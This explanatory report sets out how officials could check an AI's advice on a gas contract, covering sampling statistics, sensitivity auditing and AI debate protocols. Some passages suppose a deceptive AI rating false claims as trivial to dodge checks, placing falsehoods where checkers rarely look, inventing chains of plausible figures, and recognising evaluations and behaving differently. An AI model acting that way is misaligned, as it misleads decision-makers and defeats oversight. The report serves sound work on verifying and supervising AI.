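NATO's handbook works through the example of the Bar-Lev Line, Israel's fortifications along the Suez Canal before the 1973 war. It lists eleven assumptions behind the plan and treats eight as key. One was that Egyptian engineers would need 24 to 48 hours to breach the sand wall on the canal bank, but they did it in two hours with water jets. One of the handbook's questions about that assumption is whether faster methods existed, which an engineer could have investigated before the war.

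NATO's example, though written with hindsight, shows how a group that relies on past experience to drop an assumption can drop the wrong one. One of the three assumptions that the example does not treat as key is that Israeli intelligence could tell a false alarm from a real attack, which is very close to what failed in October 1973. The handbook's reasons are that earlier Egyptian exercises had led to costly mobilisations without an attack, and that calling up the reserves had worked.

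Davis recommends that managers ask analysts in advance what would change their minds, which may help. But one of his examples shows how easily people disregard their answers. In an essay reprinted in Bruce's *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (2016), he quotes a supervisor of the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts in 1973. The analysts had agreed not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it appeared, they decided to wait for a second sign, then a third, and by then the war had begun. The prime minister's staff should therefore record both the sign and what they will do if they see it.

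### Do structured techniques improve judgment?

Intelligence agencies teach dozens of such techniques but have seldom tested them. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found only a few relevant studies, with mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. Other studies found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held. None of the experiments the report lists tested the key assumptions check on its own.

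The RAND team also read 29 long CIA assessments from July 2014. Only six clearly used structured techniques, and one of those relied largely on a key assumptions check. That paper identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, weighed the evidence on each and considered what would follow if it were wrong. Artner and colleagues thought this made the paper better at exploring different outcomes, though less suitable for a senior reader who wanted a single forecast. They found that most of the papers using structured techniques also explored a range of outcomes, but they did not test whether these papers were more accurate. Analysts may also choose the techniques for subjects where several outcomes are easy to imagine.

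*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports a controlled experiment on a related technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts rate how well each item of evidence fits each possible explanation. Fifty British analysts read twelve facts about an invented detainee and estimated how likely he was to belong to each of four tribes. Half had just learned the technique and had to use it. They were much better at judging which facts were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other half. But their probability estimates were no more accurate than the other half's, and possibly a little less so.

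That result is bad news for anyone who hopes the technique will produce better conclusions, but it is more encouraging for staff deciding what to check, because the technique did help analysts identify the evidence that matters. However, the analysts were fairly inexperienced, and they had exact statistics for every clue, which real briefs don't provide.

Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more. The analysts' four probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.54 in the untrained group and 1.77 in the trained one. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to 1, the average error fell by 35 per cent. Averaging the adjusted probabilities across all 50 people brought the reduction to 61 per cent, though groups of two or three were enough to get most of the benefit from averaging. A prime minister's staff could use the same method to set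 the plausible ranges for the gas brief.

### Questioning the model itself

Sensitivity analysis tests the numbers in a model but not the choice of question the model answers. Saltelli and colleagues propose a broader review, called *sensitivity auditing*, for models that influence policy. Its seven rules include looking for persuasive uses of mathematics and hidden assumptions, and finding the sensitive assumptions "before these find you". *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) adds that an audit should cover the modellers' motives, the power relations around the model and the values built into it.

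A Dutch study of overhead power lines shows why the numbers are not enough. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between living near power lines and childhood leukaemia. The government then asked its public health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the association were causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with a national total of about 110.

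Reviewers later identified 35 assumptions in that calculation and ranked them at a workshop that included the institute's own experts. The most influential was that power lines cause leukaemia, which the government had told the institute to assume. Many of the assumptions that mattered most also had the weakest support. The most troublesome were hidden in figures the institute had taken from other fields, so a reviewer who checked only the institute's own steps would have missed them. The 0.8 chance of a cut given escalation could have the same problem if the AI took it from a study of sellers who depended less on gas revenue.

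Saltelli and colleagues also describe a way to record how well supported a number is. Experts rate its "pedigree" on five-point scales, one of which runs from direct measurement of a large sample down to crude speculation. The storage level would score near the top and the 0.5 for escalation near the bottom. When nobody can give a plausible range for an input, staff can start by checking the inputs that have a poor pedigree and a nearby flip point.

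The rule on persuasive mathematics matters most if someone wants a particular answer. Saltelli and colleagues quote a Douglas Adams novel in which a program starts from the desired decision and constructs plausible steps from the facts to reach it. In the gas brief, someone would only need to change the escalation probability. The AI's formula favours waiting at 0.3 and signing at 0.5, and staff could not prove either figure wrong.

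### When the AI supplies the formula

All the flip points so far depend on the AI's own account of how its premises lead to its conclusion. A small error in that account can change which checks are worth doing. If there is a 0.1 chance of a cut even when the dispute does not escalate, the flip point for escalation falls from 0.31 to 0.21, and the value of learning whether the chance of escalation is 0.2 or 0.8 falls from 3.6 units to 0.4. Staff who trusted the original formula would spend four days on a question that hardly affects the decision.

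The AI may also not have used the formula to reach its advice. This matters less if the formula describes the gas market well, because the flip points then hold however the AI reasoned. The problem is more serious when the brief gives only verbal reasons, because staff would be ranking premises by their importance to an argument the AI may not have used.

One remedy is to rerun the AI with a premise changed. Replacing a probability of 0.5 with 0.2 is a weak test, because the AI may just redo the arithmetic. Staff learn more by changing the evidence behind the estimate. They could replace the cable about stalled talks with one that reports a date for the next round, remove the old probabilities, and see whether the estimate and the advice both change. They should run each version many times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If the AI advises signing in 19 of 20 runs with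 the original cable and 18 of 20 with the altered one, the state of the talks has little influence on its advice, even if the brief describes it as important.

Staff also need a comparison in which only the wording changes. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026) cites recent findings that models' answers can change when someone rephrases a question without altering its meaning. It sets up a test of seven language models on high-stakes decisions, presenting the same probability as either a gain or a loss. For the gas brief, the two versions would be a 60 per cent chance that supply holds and a 40 per cent chance of a cut. The study design repeats runs to separate the effect of framing from ordinary variation, and tries different ways of presenting probabilities to reduce that effect.

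Such a test holds the premises constant, so the advice should stay the same. There is much less research on cases where a premise of a strategic brief changes and the advice should change too. The prime minister's staff would need both kinds of test, because if rewording the brief flips the advice as often as changing the evidence does, they cannot attribute a change in the advice to the evidence.

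As a second remedy, an official can build a separate model before reading the AI's. It can be as simple as a list of options, the events that would make each one turn out badly, and a rough estimate of how bad each combination would be. If the official's model includes cuts without escalation and the AI's doesn't, that difference is worth checking. Agreement is less informative when the official and the AI relied on the same news coverage.

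Both remedies can miss an option that everyone has overlooked. If a two-year contract cost 95 units, it would beat both of the AI's options, but changing the existing inputs would not reveal it. Saltelli and colleagues recommend opening a model to people outside the profession that built it, including those its results will affect. A gas trader, a factory manager and a housing official could each spend ten minutes reading the list of inputs and say what is missing. Staff can then work out how large each missing item would have to be to change the decision. For the two-year contract, they need only ask the seller for a price and check whether it is below 100.

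## How many claims must be checked at random, and what does a clean sample show?

After staff have dealt with the premises that could change the decision, most of the gas brief's 200 factual claims are still unchecked, and there isn't time to check them all. In a spot-check, staff verify a random sample and use it to draw a conclusion about the whole set. The strength of that conclusion depends mainly on the size of the sample.

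### The basic calculation

If 5 per cent of an AI's claims are false, one claim drawn at random is true with probability 0.95, and 59 drawn at random are all true with probability 0.95^59, which is just under 0.05. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. Staff who check 59 random claims and find no errors can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent.

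A stricter limit takes many more checks. For a limit of 1 per cent, Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* calculates 298.07, which rounds up to 299. Only 100 checks would be too few, because a set of claims with a 1 per cent error rate would pass them all 37 per cent of the time.

The rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n clean checks. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have seen no deaths in a series of more than 30 operations. They warn that a complication that hasn't happened yet may still happen.

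The 95 per cent is how often the test catches a bad set of claims, not the probability that this particular set is good. Suppose nine in ten briefs from such systems have an error rate of 5 per cent and the rest have no errors. A brief that passes all 59 checks still has a 30 per cent chance of being a bad one.

### A brief of only 200 claims

The figure of 59 assumes an endless supply of claims. In a short brief, each true claim that staff set aside makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be false, so they need fewer checks. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, gives a simple estimate of the sample needed to find at least one of b false claims among n with 95 per cent confidence:

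n(1 − exp(−3/b))

For 10 false claims among 200, this gives 52, while the exact answer is 51. Aslam, Popa and Rivest developed a similar formula in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* for election audits, where officials also have a fixed number of items to check. The table gives exact figures for the gas brief, assuming 15 minutes per check.

| False claims among the 200 | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Hours of work |
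|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 7 |
| 10 | 51 | 13 |
| 5 | 90 | 23 |
| 2 | 155 | 39 |
| 1 | 190 | 48 |

Checking a small random sample will usually reveal widespread errors. In the citation tests described earlier, even the best model's sources failed to support 23 per cent of its claims. In a brief with that error rate, a random check of 12 claims would find at least one unsupported claim about 96 per cent of the time, so staff could reject the brief after three hours of checking.

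### When the sample contains an error

Staff should decide in advance how many errors they will accept. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which auditors of American federal agencies use, has a table of sample sizes for different numbers of acceptable errors. An auditor can conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent after 45 checks with no errors, 78 with at most one or 105 with at most two. The table is for populations of more than 5,000 items, so a brief of 200 claims would need somewhat fewer checks.

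The manual advises against enlarging a sample after finding an error, unless the auditor planned for it from the start. For example, an auditor who finds one error in 45 claims might check 33 more in the hope of reaching "78 with at most one". This gives a bad set of claims a second chance to pass. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, the chance of passing rises from 10 to 14 per cent.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. One invented cable in the gas brief should worry the prime minister more than three rounding errors. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of companies listed in the United States, auditors should consider whether an error comes from carelessness, misunderstanding or fraud.

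### One decisive error

A clean sample of 51 supports the conclusion that fewer than 10 of the 200 claims are false. Up to nine could still be false, including the claim that the contract obliges the seller to deliver during a dispute. If that is the only false claim in the brief, 51 random checks have about a one in four chance (51/200) of finding it. To be 95 per cent sure of finding it, staff would have to check 190 claims.

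Spot-checks measure how many claims are false and treat all claims alike. This is their main weakness for strategic advice, which may depend on only a few of its claims.

Financial auditors have a similar problem, because one false invoice for $10 million matters more than a thousand false taxi receipts. They use *monetary unit sampling*, in which the auditor draws dollars at random instead of invoices and examines the invoice each dollar belongs to. An invoice for $1,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be examined as one for $100.

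Staff can give each claim in a brief points for importance, based on the sensitivity analysis. Suppose 10 claims could each reverse the advice and get 20 points each, 40 affect an important estimate and get 5 points each, and the other 150 get 1 point each, for a total of 550 points. Staff list the claims in random order, pick one of the first ten points at random, and check the claim at that point and at every tenth point after it. This comes to about 45 claims, because some claims are picked more than once.

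| Points per claim | Number of claims | Chance of a check, weighted by importance | Chance of a check in a plain random sample of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 100% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 40 | 50% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 150 | 10% | 22.5% |

If all the checked claims pass, the rule of three limits the total points of the false claims instead of their number. With one draw every 10 points, staff can be 95 per cent confident that false claims account for less than about 30 of the 550 points. None of those points can belong to the ten most important claims, because staff have checked all ten.

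A false 1-point claim counts as 10 points of error because it represents about nine similar claims that nobody checked, while a false 20-point claim counts as only 20 points. GAO/CIGIE apply the same rule to dollar errors. With one draw every $300,000, a $50,000 error in a $500,000 item counts as $50,000, but a $100 error in a $1,000 item counts as $30,000.

The method works less well for briefs than for accounts, because an invoice has its amount written on it, while staff have to judge how important a claim is. If they wrongly give a decisive claim 1 point, its chance of being checked falls to 10 per cent, which is lower than under plain random sampling. They also shouldn't let the AI assign the points, since a deceptive AI could rate a false claim as trivial to make a check less likely.

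### Combining targeted and random checks

A simpler approach is to check the most important claims individually and sample the rest. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item whose error could by itself exceed the total error they can tolerate. For the gas brief, staff could check the ten decisive claims and 49 drawn at random from the other 190, which would take about 15 hours. If none of the 49 is false, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 10 of the 190 are.

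Reviewers need to keep the results of hand-picked checks separate from those of the random sample. GAO and CIGIE warn that findings on hand-picked items apply only to those items. If reviewers check the ten decisive claims out of 200 and find no errors, they can't draw a statistical conclusion about the other 190.

Neither kind of check can find something the brief leaves out. Auditors deal with the same problem by sampling from a different source. The PCAOB suggests looking for sales that a company failed to record by drawing shipping documents and looking for each one in the accounts. Staff could likewise draw cables at random from the foreign ministry's file on the dispute and see whether the brief takes account of each one. If one cable in ten contradicts the brief, a random sample of 29 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does. But if only one cable in the file matters,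 staff will probably miss it.

### Allowing for a checker who misses errors

The calculation so far assumes that the checker catches every false claim. If 5 per cent of claims are false and the checker catches 80 per cent of the false ones, each check finds an error with probability 0.04 instead of 0.05. Staff then need 74 clean checks instead of 59, because the probability of 74 clean checks in a row is 0.96^74, just under 0.05. They would need 93 with a checker that misses 36 per cent of false claims, as the language model tested on research papers did.

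Vets do the same calculation to show that a herd is free of a disease. Ausvet's online calculator, *Sample size for demonstration of freedom (detection of disease)*, corrects for both a small herd and an imperfect test. With both corrections, the gas brief needs 64 clean checks instead of 51.

APHIS, the American agency responsible for animal and plant health, points out that if a laboratory tries to avoid false alarms by retesting every positive result until it is nearly certain, it will also dismiss more real cases. Similarly, if staff respond to each apparent error by searching for a reading on which the AI was right, they will mark fewer true claims as false, but they will also catch a smaller share of the false ones. They should check more claims to make up for this.

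Staff can estimate their own catch rate by having a colleague plant some false claims in the sample. But an average catch rate can hide differences between types of error. A checker who catches every wrong number but no misleading comparisons might score 80 per cent on the planted claims, and would still miss every misleading comparison however many more claims they checked.

### Claims that share a source

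Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) state the rule of three for independent trials in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Claims that share a source are not independent, because if the source is wrong, they may all be wrong.

Suppose the 200 claims come from ten sources, 20 from each, and one source is worthless. A random sample of 60 claims from the whole list will almost certainly include some from the bad source. Choosing three sources at random and checking all 20 claims from each is quicker and also makes 60 checks, but it misses the bad source 70 per cent of the time because staff have sampled only three of the ten sources.

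Random sampling solves this problem only if staff check each claim against something other than its source. If half the brief's claims come from one statistical yearbook and staff compare 59 of them with it, they test whether the AI copied the yearbook accurately, but not whether the yearbook is correct.

### Checking one brief or checking the adviser

ASTM (2023), an American standards organisation, treats a sample from a finite lot separately from a sample from an ongoing process. One brief is a finite lot, and an AI that writes briefs every week is an ongoing process. The prime minister needs to know about the brief when deciding on the contract, and about the AI when deciding whether to keep using it.

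To estimate an AI's overall error rate, staff should spread their checks over many briefs, because a sample from one brief may show only whether that brief is accurate. Suppose one brief in 20 is entirely false because the AI's search went wrong, and the rest contain no errors. The AI's overall error rate is 5 per cent. If staff check 59 claims in a single brief, they will find no errors 95 per cent of the time. If they check one claim in each of 59 briefs, they will find no errors only 5 per cent of the time.

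Spreading the checks across briefs also makes it practical to test strict limits on the error rate. Staff can't check 299 claims in a brief that has only 200, but they can check ten in each of 30 briefs. The result is an average for the period, so if the model changes partway through, staff have two smaller samples, one for each model.

### Routine briefs, crises and tests

A sample supports conclusions only about the kind of work it came from. The AI may have written 30 accurate briefs on fuel taxes and storage levels, nearly all from published statistics. A brief written during a gas dispute would rely on cables a few hours old, conflicting reports and statements by people with reasons to lie. Its error rate could be several times higher. For a similar reason, the PCAOB says auditors should ideally select items from the whole period under audit.

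Real crises are rare, so staff might test the AI on a mock one, but the AI may recognise it as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the internal activity of all six models studied differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

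Evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test act differently in it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which adjusting models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a 2026 study of reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers. Still, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

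Staff can avoid much of this by sampling claims from briefs the AI wrote for real use, and drawing them only after it has finished. The AI then can't take special care over the claims that staff will check. If it knows that checks happen, it may take more care over every claim, which would be a benefit.

### When the threat of a check is enough

A random check can prevent false claims as well as find them. Let g be what an adviser gains from a false claim that nobody catches, L what it loses if caught, and q the probability of getting caught. On average, lying gains (1 − q)g and costs qL. It doesn't pay if

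qL ≥ (1 − q)g, which is the same as q ≥ g/(g + L)

To deter lies, staff need to catch one in five if the penalty is four times the gain from lying, and half if the penalty and gain are equal. Checking 51 of the 200 claims gives each false claim about a one in four chance of discovery, which is enough only if the penalty is at least 2.9 times the gain. A checker who catches only 80 per cent of the lies they examine would have to check more claims to have the same effect.

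*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies this trade-off using the example of a home exam. Students report their own scores and can cheat freely, but the teacher can retest some of them. Honesty must be every student's best policy whatever the others do, and no honest student may lose marks. The aim is to give accurate grades with few retests, whereas Carroll and Egorov's random check was meant to reveal everything the sender knows.

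Their scheme gives everyone a minimum grade, γ, without a check. A student who reports a higher score, t, faces a retest with probability

(t − γ)/(t + ξ)

where a student caught cheating gets a grade of −ξ. With γ at zero, this is the earlier inequality, with t as the gain and ξ as the penalty. Meir and colleagues prove that for any scheme that meets their conditions, some version of this one needs no more retests and gives grades at least as accurate. On the real distribution of scores in the SAT, an American university admissions test, retesting 20 per cent of students keeps average grade inflation below 5 per cent, even if cheats get nothing worse than a zero.

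The probability of a retest rises with the score the student reports, because a bigger lie brings a bigger gain. This is a second reason to check the important claims in the gas brief more often. With a fixed penalty of 4, a 20 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter a lie worth 1, but deterring a lie worth 16 takes an 80 per cent chance.

### What counts as a penalty for an AI

The simplest penalty for a false claim is for the prime minister to reject the AI's advice. Suppose the AI's only goal is for the government to sign, and an honest brief would achieve that with probability 0.6. A false claim makes success certain unless staff catch it. In the formula, t is 1, γ is 0.6 and ξ is zero, so staff must catch the lie at least 40 per cent of the time. If an honest brief would succeed only 10 per cent of the time, they must catch it at least 90 per cent of the time. Rejection therefore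 deters lying least when the honest case for signing is poor, which is when a lie would do the most harm.

A developer has more at stake than a single decision, because a government can write refunds into the contract, publish the error rates it finds or switch to another supplier. These penalties affect the AI only through how the developer builds and trains it, so they may do little about a system already in use.

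A developer can lower the model's reward in training whenever a checker finds a false claim. This could make the model more accurate, but it could also teach it to put false claims where checkers rarely look. The sample should therefore include claims of every kind, even those that take a long time to check.

Checkers who sometimes mark a true claim as false cause trouble here too, because a heavy penalty then falls on honest work, and a model might learn to leave out true claims that are hard to confirm. Meir and colleagues deal with unreliable retests by replacing the penalty with a scoring rule. In the simplest version, a student who reports a score of t faces a retest with probability t. The grade is t + 1/4 if there is no retest, and 3/4 less than twice the retest score if there is one. The student's average grade is highest when t is the score they expect to get on a retest, even though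 luck affects any single result.

An AI could do the same by giving the probability that each claim would pass a check. But this would require many checks. If students' abilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, this version retests half the students and still inflates some grades by a quarter of the scale. At that rate, the staff would have to check about 100 of the brief's 200 claims.

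## Can the reasoning be checked one step at a time?

Spot-checks of the 200 factual claims don't test the synthesis. To test it, officials could have the AI write out its reasoning in small steps, each simple enough for an official to judge. If every step from the stalled talks to "sign now" passed, the prime minister would no longer have to take the final weighing on trust. AI safety researchers have worked on this idea for years, because it might let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

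### Judging a step without seeing the rest

*Factored evaluation* means splitting an argument into steps and giving each to a judge who sees only that step. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested it on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example, that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then used subclaims and short quotations to defend the claim, whether it was true or false. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step.

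The judges had not read the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones, with about four steps each. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Under the most favourable scoring rule, step-by-step judging accepted 10 of the true claims and only 1 of the false ones. But the team chose that rule after seeing the results. It was also unusually strict, because roughly speaking a single very sceptical judge could get a claim rejected. Under a more moderate rule, only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half expected by chance.

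The results depended so much on the rule because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate for most steps was above 50 per cent, even for steps the experts had written to be false.

The team examined nine false claims that had passed and found that in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The gas brief could have the same gap. "The talks have stalled" and "the seller is angry" might both pass, although nothing shows that the seller is angry enough to cut supplies.

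Other errors arose because the evidence was spread across the whole text. One review called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which made them sound like school pupils. Several remarks throughout the review showed that they were adults, but no short quotation did. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, when a reviewer conveyed an opinion through two paragraphs of description and never stated it. A diplomat's cable can also convey an opinion without stating it.

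This was an exploratory study of one-page texts, and critics could object only by quoting. Ought's team expected better results if critics could explain their objections. AI judges working step by step have since done well on faults within a single step, such as the invented citations in Saldivar and Slivinski's tests, but faults between steps are harder to catch.

### Errors that nobody can locate

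AI debate, which researchers proposed in 2018, might help a judge who can't find the flaw alone. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and narrow their dispute round by round until it concerns one small point that a person can settle. A dishonest debater, unlike a single adviser, has an opponent with an incentive to show the judge the faulty step.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of this method with human debaters, who argued about physics problems in front of judges. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but failed at least one easy physics question. The researchers found rules that dealt with several dishonest tactics, including evasive answers and ambiguous wording. They found none that dealt with *obfuscated arguments*, in which the conclusion is false but no participant can feasibly find the faulty step.

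A simple recipe from logic shows how such an argument works. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which. The debater then splits each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, and even the debater doesn't know which one is false. In ordinary language, the debater picks subclaims that sound relevant and would probably be true if the answer were right.

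The honest critic may have strong reasons to reject F that are unrelated to A. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. If a debater insists that the number is prime because it has no factor below some point and none above it, the critic knows that one of those statements is false. But to say which, the critic would have to find a factor, which is much harder than running the test.

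A judge might notice that something was odd about that argument. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, because honest arguments were long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano describe two honest arguments that each had about 30 steps when less than half complete. The biggest disagreement about any final step was between near certainty and 96 per cent, so a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. In both kinds of debate, the judge sees a complicated argument in which one side says a flaw is unlikely and the other says it is likely. A judge who rejected every such argument would also reject sound ones.

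Nobody knows how often this would happen with AI advisers. Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, says that later experiments on supervising AI were too underpowered to detect the problem.

### Ten reasonable estimates in the gas brief

Suppose the prime minister's staff ask the AI to justify its 0.5 probability of escalation. It lists a chain of ten events that all have to happen, such as the mediator giving up and the seller's parliament passing a new tariff law. It gives each event a probability of 0.933 if the earlier ones have happened, and the ten probabilities multiply to 0.5.

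Staff examine the events one at a time and object to none of them. But suppose the correct probability for each is 0.88. The chance of escalation is then only 0.28, and the chance of a cut is 0.22. Waiting would cost 97.8 units on average, less than the 100 for signing. Ten errors of about five percentage points, each too small for anyone to call a mistake, have together reversed the advice.

A critic may know that only one in five similar disputes has escalated, which is a good reason to think 0.5 is too high. But that does not show which of the ten figures is wrong, and objecting slightly to all of them sounds like quibbling. The AI may not have intended this. It could have settled on 0.5 early and then produced ten figures that fit.

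In this case the whole estimate is easier to test than its parts. By ordinary statistical standards, staff would need records of nearly 200 comparable events for each of the ten steps to tell a step probability of 0.933 from 0.88. They would need only about 30 comparable disputes to tell an overall probability of 0.5 from 0.28.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

In the debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, the critic had to find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate without this requirement. One AI, the *prover*, answers a question and splits its case into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits the subclaim into smaller ones.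 This continues until a subclaim is small enough for a person to judge.

The scoring depends on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. Suppose the estimator gives a probability of 0.6 that the mediator will give up. The prover challenges this as too low and splits the claim into parts, and the estimator's probabilities for the parts imply 0.8. The prover then wins points in proportion to the 0.2 gap, and the estimator loses the same number. If the parts had implied 0.4, the prover would have lost points. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the implied probability. The stakes rise each round, so an estimator that gives misleading probabilities early on still loses overall even if it isn't caught until late.

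Suppose the prover presents 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.99. Whichever one the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only 0.01 and the prover wins almost nothing. To do better, the prover would have to find an estimate that is clearly wrong. In the gas example, the estimator could give each of the ten events a probability of 0.88, and the AI would have to show that one of those probabilities was too low.

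Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does, if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and has a stable argument. Here d is the number of rounds of splitting and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. They also prove that for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the average reward to at most

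P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where P(correct) is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that often answers wrongly therefore earns less than an honest one, so training for reward should favour correct answers.

The proof has practical limits. The computation the estimator needs grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so each split can have only a few. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it uses the true answers, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that training finds a similar estimator.

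The stability assumption excludes more. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. If two-thirds of studies support a drug and a simple majority is enough, ρ is 4. If ten events must all happen, ρ is 10, so a 5% chance of error in each could create up to a 50% chance that the conclusion changes. The paper originally defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected it.

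If a prover has only unstable arguments, it loses even when it is right. The protocol has to work this way because it has no way to distinguish a sound but unstable argument from an obfuscated one. In the prime minister's case, a good argument for signing could fail merely because it depends on a long chain of events.

Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, but the prime minister has only one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might use such an average to argue that an AI research assistant is safe after debate training. The argument applies only to work in which a few errors do little harm and which involves no value judgments,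 and the gas contract meets neither condition.

### The price of a sensitive argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for the same class of stable arguments, with a guarantee for each question. The AI splits its claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. A critic, which can be another AI, calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit fixed in advance, the AI loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks one subclaim at random, with more important ones more likely to be chosen, and the AI has to defend it in the same way. This repeats until a person judges the last subclaim.

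The critic can check a subclaim at random without knowing which one is false. Suppose the AI claims that most studies support a drug and says that two-thirds do. If in fact no more than half do, the AI must have misreported at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those it counted as supportive. Checking one of those supportive studies at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If the AI says that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single misreported study could make the claim false, and a random check of one of the 50 would then have only a one in 50 chance of finding it.

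The sensitivity, ρ, is the inverse of that chance. If an argument has d levels of splitting, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table applies this to an argument with three levels whose splits all have the same form.

| Form of each split | Sensitivity | Chance that one debate exposes a false answer | Debates for a 95% chance of exposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the subclaims hold, and a majority is enough | 4 | At least 1 in 64 | 191 |
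| Ten subclaims, all of which must hold | 10 | At least 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 50 of 99 subclaims hold, and a majority is enough | 50 | At least 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |

Checking one step at a time can save an enormous amount of work for the first form, since an argument with 99 subclaims in every split has almost a million final points after three levels. It saves no work for the chain of ten, which has only 1,000 final points after three levels, so it would be quicker to check them all.

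Li and colleagues prove that an honest AI with a stable argument always wins, and that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no other method that uses human judgment only by asking people for verdicts can do much better. A cleverer debate of this kind would therefore not solve the problem with the ten-event chain. Staff would need to know more about the question, or the AI would need a more stable argument.

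### How many passed checks are enough?

Both debate protocols assume the human judges the final point correctly, but Ought's judges often disagreed about small steps. Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes in their model of a person questioning an AI. The model adapts the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover.

The person starts with an evidence score of 1. A failed check ends the review, and the person rejects the claim. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/r, where

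r = 1 − c(1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5 per cent, the score has to reach 20.

Suppose each check has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a false claim, and the person carries out 98 per cent of checks correctly. Each passed check then multiplies the score by 1.96, so five passed checks are enough. If the AI always supplies what the person asks for, a true claim passes all five checks at least 90 per cent of the time.

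Weak checks must be repeated many more times. For a conference schedule that might break only one of its 100 requirements, an organiser who carries out 90 per cent of the random checks correctly needs 332 passes. If each slip makes a good entry look bad, a flawless schedule has practically no chance of passing them all. For it to pass nine times out of ten, the organiser could make only about one slip in 2,800 checks.

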